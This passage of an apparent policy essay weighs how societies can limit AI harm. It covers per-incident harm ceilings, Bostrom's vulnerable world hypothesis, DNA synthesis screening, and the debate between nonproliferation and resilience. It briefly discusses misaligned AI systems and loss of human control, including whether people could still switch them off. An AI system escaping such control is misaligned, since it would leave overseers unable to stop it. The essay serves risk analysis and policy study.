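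Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, though. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defence in 1914, and the war was long and exceptionally deadly. A steady average over centuries can also hide short periods when one side had an overwhelming advantage, and the later return to a normal balance did not by itself restore the independence of countries conquered in those periods. Criminals also have less incentive to develop defences, since a thief with an AI agent has few computers of his own to protect.

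### Defenders who fall behind

Models with one attacker and one defender leave out the differences between defenders. Suppose a gang puts 8 units of effort into each of two programs with ten flaws. It can expect to find 0.8 usable flaws in a browser whose maker puts in 9 units, and 7.2 in appointment software whose small supplier puts in 1. AI could make the browser safer than ever while successful attacks increase overall, because the gang will choose the appointment software.

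Most hospitals and schools rely on suppliers to find software flaws, and only install the fixes themselves. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and staff cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw the worm used two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it.

In the PaperCut attacks, 204 of the 440 compromised installations were in education and 8 were in health or social care. GreyNoise thinks these numbers mostly reflect who buys the software, so schools are not necessarily worse defended than other organisations. But many organisations had still not installed an emergency patch several days after its release. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control in seven minutes, far too quickly for an administrator who checks security alerts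 once a day to intervene.

AI tools that find flaws would do little for such organisations, which would gain more from help with installing patches, or from not having to install them. PaperCut also sells an online version, and the attacker hit only the version that customers run themselves. When a supplier runs the software, it can repair every customer's copy at once, but a single break-in at the supplier could reach all of those customers. A school that can't install an emergency patch within four days should probably accept that risk, while a bank with its own security team might reasonably refuse it.

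## Harm without an upper limit per incident

Trial and error works only if enough people survive each error to correct it. A school that loses its printer server to criminals can rebuild it, and other schools can learn from the break-in. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, killing 56 people. The worst a single Comet could have done was kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. The most harm that a single accident or attack can do is its per-incident ceiling.

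### Surviving a hundred trials

Suppose each trial of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, meaning a loss so large that nobody can carry on afterwards. The chance of surviving 100 trials is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Repeated risks work out very differently when people can recover from a loss than when they can't. If a firm earns $50,000 from each trial and has a 1 per cent chance each time of an accident costing $1 million, it can expect to be $4 million ahead after 100 trials. If an accident would instead close the firm for good, it has a 63 per cent chance of closing before it completes the 100 trials, however attractive each trial looks on its own.

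Learning can improve these odds. If people learn from smaller mistakes and halve the risk of ruin every ten trials, their chance of survival is about 82 per cent however long they continue. Half of the total risk falls in the first ten trials, before they have learned anything. Trial and error can work where ruin is possible, but only if people learn early from small errors how to prevent a ruinous one.

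### Wildavsky and Bostrom

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them centrally, as when a government forbids a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience is the capacity to "cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book.

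Wildavsky thought modern societies relied far too much on anticipation. Officials can't tell which of the dangers they imagine will turn out to be real, so they spend heavily on preventing things that would never have happened. Forbidding a trial also loses its benefits, some of which make people safer. He thought wealth was better protection than prediction, because a rich society has more to spare when something unexpected happens. An earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, a much poorer city, killed thousands.

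Wildavsky also argued that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. When some firms fail, for example, the others learn from them. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, objected that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the trial. He also thought Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit for longer lives, since governments had helped by monitoring public health and looking for hazards in advance.

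Wildavsky allowed exceptions. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a more extreme exception, a situation so precarious that the slightest error could lead to catastrophe. People would then have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

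In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to deal with danger from car accidents, poisonous foods and epidemics, and humanity as a whole recovered from all of them. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it ever happened.

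Bostrom's and Wildavsky's positions conflict only over technologies whose possible harm has no upper limit, or none that anybody knows of. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out trial and error where the damage is limited, as when a firm goes bankrupt but the economy survives. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice also assumes that the whole survives when a part fails. For technologies without a known limit, Bostrom is right that waiting for the first error would be useless. But Wildavsky's doubts about foresight apply there too, probably with more force, because nobody has experience of such a disaster to learn from.

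Martin Katzman, who reviewed *Searching for Safety* for the Cato Institute's journal, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences aren't catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones. His advice is of little use for a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, as many people fear AI will be.

### How the worst case grows

Some kinds of harm have no obvious ceiling, even though most incidents are small. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. The death tolls of attacks that killed at least 10 people fit a power law, in which the probability that an attack kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). They estimated the exponent α, which determines how quickly large attacks become rare, at 2.4 ± 0.1.

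The chance that an attack kills at least x people then falls in proportion to x^(−1.4), because adding up all the larger attacks takes 1 off the exponent. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times as rare. The deadliest of n attacks will typically be about as large as an attack that only one in n exceeds:

largest ≈ 10 × n^(1/(α − 1))

With an exponent of 2.4, a tenfold increase in the number of attacks makes the largest one about five times as deadly (10^(1/1.4) ≈ 5.2). The table compares this with a lower exponent, under which large attacks are more common.

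| Attacks killing 10 or more | Deaths in the largest, exponent 2.4 | Deaths in the largest, exponent 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,200 | 100,000 |

The real data include roughly 1,100 attacks of this size, and for that many the formula gives a death toll of about 1,500 for the largest. The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest attack killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as large as the World Trade Center attack in those forty years. The range is wide partly because two other curves, on which very large attacks are rarer, fit the data about as well as a power law.

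They got a similar answer using only attacks from before 2001, so small attacks had already given some warning of a very large one. In a rejoinder to critics, Clauset and Woodard (2014) suggested that the frequency of much less severe events may allow accurate estimates of large ones. This is encouraging for trial and error, since it means people can learn something about a catastrophe without having one. In a *Discussion* of their paper (2014), however, a critic questioned predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard themselves doubted the pattern would hold in the long term, because technology and politics change.

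The exponent was only 1.93 for international attacks, in which the attacker and target came from different countries. When the exponent is below 2, the size of the largest event grows faster than the number of events. Ten times as many attacks would make the largest about 12 times as deadly, so a single attack could account for much of the total. The formula has no upper limit, although the actual death toll cannot exceed the world's population.

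More people able to attack would mean more attacks, but a technology that made each attack more powerful could also lower the power-law exponent. With 1,000 attacks, lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.0 makes the worst attack typically about seven times as severe, a larger increase than would come from ten times as many attacks. Nobody has estimated an exponent for AI incidents, and the few serious cases so far would be a poor basis for an estimate.

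### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

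Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and somebody else would soon have had the same idea. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. In Bostrom's account, some people destroy cities out of hatred, for money or just to see what happens. At best, the survivors live under constant surveillance. Otherwise, society collapses.

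The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

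He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or something as bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis can hold even if each use of a weapon does limited harm. A homemade nuclear bomb could destroy only one city, and if each bomb killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 of them to reach his threshold for deaths. He thinks hundreds of people might each use one if it were easy enough. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen in the same time that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within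 a few years. A low limit on harm per incident therefore protects a society only if incidents are also fairly rare, which depends on how many people are able and willing to cause them.

### Recipes for ruin

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects someone to find one eventually if research continues under present institutions, and he expects that superintelligent AI would probably make this happen much sooner. He thinks an obedient AI in the hands of a doomsday sect could be as dangerous as a disobedient one, because the underlying problem is the power the system provides.

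Whether a recipe leads to ruin depends partly on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population might not harm another that is already immune, so it matters whether the vaccine or the pathogen comes first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people had invented. One example would be a cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth, though he considers that implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously.

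He admits that the case is hard to prove. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail today, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, and people who know of a plausible route have good reason not to publish it. This is a fair explanation for the missing evidence, but he could give the same explanation if no such route existed.

| | What it implies about a ceiling | What it leaves open |
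|---|---|---|
| Wildavsky, 1988 | Most errors are small enough for society to learn from | Which large-scale harms society should prevent in advance |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Some risks have no ceiling short of extinction or permanent ruin | How likely most of them are |
| Bostrom, 2019 | One enormous incident or many moderate ones could devastate civilisation | Whether anyone will ever invent such a technology |
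| Nielsen, 2024 | People will probably discover a cheap method that has no low ceiling | When, and whether any defence would work |

### Technologies that already lacked a low ceiling

AI wouldn't be the first technology without a low limit on the harm one incident could cause. The United States and the Soviet Union had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak in 1986. Bostrom describes the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In biology, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones.

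The earlier technologies that could do the most damage in a single incident never spread to millions of people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Dynamite, cars, rifles and malicious software did reach millions, but the damage each could do in a single incident was limited. History therefore has many examples of people adapting to widely available technologies that do limited damage per incident, and a few of governments restricting technologies that can do far more. It has no example of a society living with a technology that was both that dangerous and usable by almost anyone. If AI becomes such a technology, neither group of precedents would be much of a guide.

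The harm from AI has been limited so far. Even the PaperCut attacker is known to have taken full control of only about a dozen networks, and the largest known frauds have cost individual companies millions of dollars. No AI incident has come close to Bostrom's threshold.

This record is good evidence that today's incidents are usually small, but much weaker evidence about how large the worst future ones will be. If the severity of AI incidents followed a power law with the same exponent as terrorist attacks, the worst of the first 100 would typically be about 27 times smaller than the worst of the first 10,000. People would see only modest harm early on, whether or not there was a low limit on the harm one AI incident could cause.

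The way a kind of harm spreads is better evidence of how much damage one incident could do. An attack on printer software can reach only the organisations that use that software, but a new pathogen could reach almost anyone. The most harm a misaligned AI system could do would depend on what it could control and whether people could still switch it off, so that limit would rise as people gave such systems more responsibility.

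### What prevention could cost

Avoiding one danger can expose people to another. Just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, that it had not refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk. Germany, for example, decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and replaced much of their electricity by burning coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

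People can imagine more disasters than they have the resources to prevent. An essay published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares arguments about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. It also argues that people lack the power to build something that could kill everyone, and that they can recover from any mistakes they make.

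The comparison with Pascal fits some arguments better than others. If the risk of ruin is 1 in a billion per trial, the chance of ruin in 100 trials is 1 in 10 million, and giving up the benefits would be foolish. If the risk is 1 per cent per trial, ruin within 100 trials is more likely than not. The strength of the case for precaution therefore depends on the probability, which nobody has measured well for AI. The essay's second claim is that harm has an upper limit, but nuclear arsenals make it hard to be confident of that.

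In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has never seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns that extreme but unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. Clauset and Woodard partly support him, as they found no dramatic change in the risk of a very large attack over the decades they studied. However, a sudden discovery wouldn't show up in the data beforehand. In 1930, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by plotting the power of conventional explosives.

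Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, and thinks two of them could achieve only a little. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks a general halt would be unrealistic and disastrous, but he would slow especially dangerous research and speed up protective research. The second is to change people's motives. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a single remaining person might be enough to cause the destruction.

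He has more hope for extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his example of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 a year for each person, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A government couldn't build the system in the days between a discovery and its first use, so it might have to build the system in advance and leave it on standby.

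Universal surveillance could be worse than the danger it was built to prevent, and its harm has no obvious upper limit either. Bostrom acknowledges that it might help a despot resist a rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. By his 2002 definition, a tyranny that nobody could ever end would be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently limit what people could become. A system that removed a 5 per cent chance of devastation but added a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would hardly be an improvement. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the harms, and he recommends starting with narrower measures.

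### Building a ceiling

Some technologies have a low ceiling because of physics. Others can be given one, and isolation is the most direct method. Suppose that each organisation an attack compromises passes it on to R others on average. If R is below 1, the expected number of victims is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each victim of an attack leads to R more on average, an R of 0.5 gives an average total of 2 victims, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. At 1 or above, the average has no limit until the attack begins to run out of targets. Anything that separates organisations, such as keeping a power station's controls off the internet, lowers R. Outbreaks can exceed the average, but far larger ones become rare when R is well below 1. Isolation can fail through carelessness, as when a misunderstanding left one of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet.

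Redundancy helps people recover if the spare parts don't fail together, a condition that Short calls critical to Wildavsky's argument. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had about 150 servers around the world with copies of the data that controlled access to its systems, so if one broke, any other could replace it. But the servers were all connected, and NotPetya wiped every one except a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy.

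Restricting access limits who can cause the worst incidents. In 1978 smallpox apparently escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. Health officials kept the outbreak small by quarantining and vaccinating hundreds of people, and only her mother also caught the disease. Other laboratories then gave up or destroyed their samples, until only one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially held the virus, which made another outbreak less likely.

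Bostrom proposes something similar for synthetic DNA, with a few closely monitored companies making it to order so that customers don't need their own machines. An AI company can likewise limit which systems its agents reach, how much money they spend and how many copies run at once. Nobody can impose those limits on a downloaded model, so the banks, laboratory suppliers and power stations it might be used against have to limit the harm themselves. If a dominant recipe for ruin exists, even these barriers would fail, and Nielsen thinks the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it.

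People can also misjudge an upper limit, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 when it does, the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than calculated. Testing each barrier separately helps to find such mistakes. For example, a hospital can disconnect its network for a day and restore its records from a backup, losing only that day if the backup doesn't work.

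## Which lessons from past technologies still hold

A good backup restores a hospital's records whether a thief, a careless clerk or an AI agent wiped them. Most other ways of coping with past technologies depend on more conditions. Some work only if there is a person to punish, and others only if the technology changes slowly or its maker can reach every copy.

The table shows whether each of nine lessons still holds for AI. A lesson holds if AI meets the condition it depends on. It fails if AI doesn't meet that condition and nobody knows how to restore it. The remaining lessons will hold if somebody first builds what is needed to restore their conditions.

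| Lesson | What it depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the physical steps that attacks must pass through | Attackers need materials, equipment or money that someone else controls | Holds |
| Prepare for recovery | Enough survives to rebuild from | Holds |
| Layer several imperfect defences | The layers fail for different reasons | Holds if people build layers that don't share a model |
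| Make those who can prevent harm pay for it | They own enough to feel the bill | Holds if governments first require insurance and fine near misses |
| Give defenders early access | Defenders can finish repairs before attackers catch up | Holds if defenders get quicker ways to install repairs |
| Report incidents | People notice incidents and know how much others use the technology | Holds if developers publish usage figures |
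| Punish offenders | Police can trace the harm to someone who ordered it | Holds if records link agents to people; fails if nobody gave the order |
| Recall faulty products | The maker can reach every copy | Fails for downloaded weights |
| Wait for data before regulating | Early harms are small and resemble later ones | Fails for the most serious harms |

### Protecting the physical steps

However good an AI model's advice is, a bank can still refuse a fraudster's payment and a laboratory supplier can still refuse an attacker's order, but hacking usually has no step where a third party can refuse.

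Screening of synthetic DNA is the most developed example. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen compare orders with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but nobody had to use it. In June 2026, life scientists, security experts, former White House officials and others asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

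The US government introduced a partial requirement on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

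The policy gets its force from federal funding, so it doesn't bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also weaken the rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes three American specialists who welcome screening but see gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about its exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it leaves out machines already in laboratories, and that people can modify pathogens in other ways. Drew Endy of Stanford isn't sure NIST will get the money for the work.

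Congress could close the largest gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every gene synthesis supplier selling to American customers to screen its orders, and would test the screening with audits and simulated attacks. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

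Imperfect screening is still useful if suppliers report the orders they refuse. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. A customer who could keep trying other suppliers without being reported would get the order filled within five attempts about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.72⁵). If every refusal is reported to the FBI, the chance of getting the order filled before being reported is 28 per cent.

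The calculation assumes that bad actors are equally likely to try any supplier, and reports help only if someone investigates them. The calculation also explains why Monrad and colleagues include the target of keeping bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

### Preparing for recovery

Recovery works against harms nobody predicted and doesn't require identifying the culprit. Bengio and colleagues list examples such as offline backups, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and networks divided into sections so that one infected section doesn't bring down the rest. These also help against natural epidemics and ordinary computer failures, so the money isn't wasted if the feared attack never comes.

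However, organisations have to recover together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with perfect backups would have a similar problem if its electricity or drug supplier were still out of action.

AI could slowly make this lesson harder to apply. An organisation that hands its record-keeping to AI agents may lose the staff who could do the job by hand. A backup is also of little use if only the failed system can read it. Keeping some people trained and running occasional drills without AI would help, though managers will be tempted to cut both.

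The ability to recover may also discourage attacks, since an attacker gains less from damage that people can quickly repair. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases a strategy against biological attack on this idea, which is a form of deterrence by denial. But *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". This lesson also holds only for disasters that leave people alive to recover.

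### Lessons that need something built first

Layered defences work best when the layers are very different from each other, such as a model's refusal, a supplier's check on an order and a hospital's stockpile of medicine. A company that uses copies of one model to check each other loses much of this benefit. It can regain most of it by using a mix of different models, human reviewers and ordinary software, and by testing whether the same trick gets past all of them.

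Liability has little effect on losses larger than a developer's assets, so governments would have to require insurance or set safety rules as well. Bengio and colleagues point out that another gap in liability is that the people best placed to limit the damage often didn't cause it. A water company that improves its defences, for example, gets only part of the benefit. Governments could fine the company after a break-in, but tax credits or contracts that reward good security might work sooner.

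The American DNA policy shows how a penalty can fall on people who can prevent harm. A university that could lose research money over one careless biologist has a strong reason to supervise all its biologists, and can do so much more easily than a federal inspector.

Early access gives defenders an advantage only if they can act on what they learn, and Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than people could fix them. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to have AI-assisted tests of their defences, and want rewards for outsiders who find flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Both measures would help people find flaws, but not install fixes, which is slower.

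Incident reports are much more useful alongside a count of how often people use the technology, but AI developers rarely publish one. DNA suppliers are in a better position because they know how many orders they filled and how many they flagged, so they could show whether suspicious orders are becoming more common.

If records link an AI agent to the person who controls it, punishment still deters that person from ordering it to steal. Better attribution, the tracing of an attack to its source, would also help, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat it as a deterrent in itself. Neither helps when nobody gave the order, and in that case the remaining option is to penalize the companies that build and deploy agents.

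### Recall and waiting for data

A company can still recall a model that runs on its own servers, much as a carmaker can recall a car. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to address dangerous defects when it decides whether to publish them.

Developers often defend that decision by comparing a new model with models people can already download, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total rises by 63 per cent, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Regulators would need to compare new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival.

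Waiting for data before regulating worked tolerably well for cars, because crashes were frequent and each did limited harm. It remains sensible for narrow uses of AI, such as driverless taxis, but it is a poor rule for an ability that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody misuses it. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while rules made too late leave people exposed.

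Mistakes in rules do less damage when the rules expire or come up for review. The American DNA policy has to be reviewed at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to shorten that to two. Even two years would be slow for rules on AI models, so those would need more frequent reviews or thresholds that officials can change quickly.

### Whether to restrict access

Seven of the nine lessons are about living with a technology that has already spread. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead argue for nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors" such as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on AI. They expect great powers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage,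 but consider terrorists too unpredictable for that, so they want to limit what terrorists can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, that companies protect their model weights from theft, and that developers build safeguards that stop dangerous uses. A seller of high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be, and the chips could report their approximate location and switch off if smuggled abroad. The researchers cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its benchmark scores.

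The correlation is good evidence that chips matter for building the best models. It is much weaker evidence that tracking chips will keep a particular ability away from terrorists, because that ability needs less computing over time, and someone else may already have paid for the training. GLM-5.2 runs on six data-centre chips that a criminal could rent. A Chinese company chose to publish the model's weights, so better security against theft would not have kept them private. The plan will therefore work for long only if governments, including China's, also restrict what their own companies publish.

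Kapoor and Narayanan object to that step. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet seen, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They think serious enforcement of nonproliferation would require licences for models and control over open-weight releases, and perhaps restrictions on where researchers can travel. They argue that new technologies would bring the same demands, making the powers permanent, and that these measures would gain a few months at most. "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint," they write, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

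Their worry about escalation is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to reject every restriction. They themselves regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and countries have restricted sensitive exports for decades without licensing every piece of research.

A more damaging objection is that governments may not build the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two admit that the American record is poor. Resilience needs Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, while the president can restrict a few companies without them. Relying on resilience is bad advice if governments refuse to pay for it. But the same government would have to enforce nonproliferation year after year, against a growing number of people, and there is little reason to expect it to do that better.

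Relying on developers to hold back and relying on defences can both fail, and which failure is worse depends on the harm. Suppose ten companies could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent, and one release exposes everyone. If instead 1,000 hospitals each have a 99 per cent chance of being well defended, about ten will be badly defended. That is a serious but limited problem if the threat is ransomware, but in a new epidemic one undefended place could start an outbreak that reaches everywhere else.

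The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a similar case to Kapoor and Narayanan's, predicting that AI security will come to resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear nonproliferation. The comparison fits hacking and scams well, but banks accept some fraud each year as a cost of doing business, and nobody could run biosecurity that way. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for AI abilities that people could use to start an epidemic and weakest for those used in ordinary cybercrime.

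The two sides agree more on DNA screening than their principles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it as resilience, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for the safeguards AI companies should adopt. Yet the American policy has all three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts before any known attack of the kind it is meant to prevent, it burdens honest biologists, and it came from the executive branch. It is acceptable because the burden is small and an attacker would find it hard to avoid what is screened. Those are better tests of a restriction on AI than whether someone calls it nonproliferation.

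Toner's proposed adaptation buffer, a short delay that people use to prepare, lies between the two positions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and Hendrycks and colleagues' controls could lengthen the delay. All of them could support a developer testing a new model, giving it to defenders and waiting some months before releasing it widely.

They would still disagree about what to do if the preparations weren't finished in time. Repeatedly extending the delay would turn it into the indefinite control that Toner opposes. A government could reduce the temptation to extend it by naming, at the start, the preparations it wants and the date it expects each to be complete.

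That date has to be realistic. The White House finished the DNA policy 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy will take 340 days to come fully into force. The 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier were all seven months or less. Those estimates cover hacking and general ability, so the delay in biology may differ. But a government that starts preparing only when a dangerous model appears will probably finish too late.

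### What governments and companies have built

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that efforts to build resilience to AI were uneven and largely untested. They sort the measures by whether they help society resist a shock, keep functioning during it, recover from it or change to prepare for the next one. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-made content are at an early stage. Most of the measures come from work on other dangers, so there is little evidence of how well they work against harm from AI.

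Funding for resilience is small compared with spending on AI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers. The other commitments that Bengio and colleagues list, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the AI Security Institute, total less than $70 million. Private investors put about 500 times as much, $33.9 billion, into generative AI in 2024. Anthropic later offered up to $100 million in free use of its model for Project Glasswing, which exceeds those smaller commitments combined, but this is access to a product Anthropic already had.

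Governments have mostly made narrow commitments. The AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, from a £4 million budget, for research on protecting society's systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for tools that translate old software into a safer programming language, which would remove a whole class of flaws no matter who is looking for them. Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the European Union's voluntary code, which commits them to track and report serious incidents. These measures are useful, but none of them pays for a hospital to replace its vulnerable equipment.

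Governments can use the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) to find where their country is weak and decide where to spend more. It covers a country's vulnerability, meaning the conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. It also covers coping capacity, meaning what the country could do straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity, meaning its longer-term measures to reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, the number of available security professionals would count towards coping capacity, and the training of future ones towards adaptive capacity.

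Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. The results suggested that the country should strengthen its medical stockpiles, screen purchases of chemical and biological materials, and improve the government's computer security. The trial couldn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what enough would be, and some of the information was out of date. They limited the trial to cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control over AI but found the definitions too underdeveloped, so the framework offers the least guidance on the danger for which precedents are also least helpful.

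Simons and colleagues extended the framework in 2026 to companies that deploy AI agents, with 16 indicators such as whether people can quickly stop an agent and whether the company reports incidents. They tested it on 21 public documents from Microsoft, searching for 306 keywords and reading the matching passages. Microsoft's commitments were strongest where they also helped sell its products, as with security tools and ways to verify an agent's identity. They were weaker on emergency shutdowns, fixed limits on what agents may do, and compensation for people harmed by agents.

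Counting keywords alone would have made Microsoft look better. Fixed risk limits had the most matching passages of any indicator, 25, but firm commitments on them were among the weakest. The study examined only what Microsoft had published, so the company may do more than its documents show, or less. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well go on to have fewer or less serious incidents. Nobody has done this yet, and it would require companies to disclose their incidents, which the study found Microsoft reluctant to commit to.
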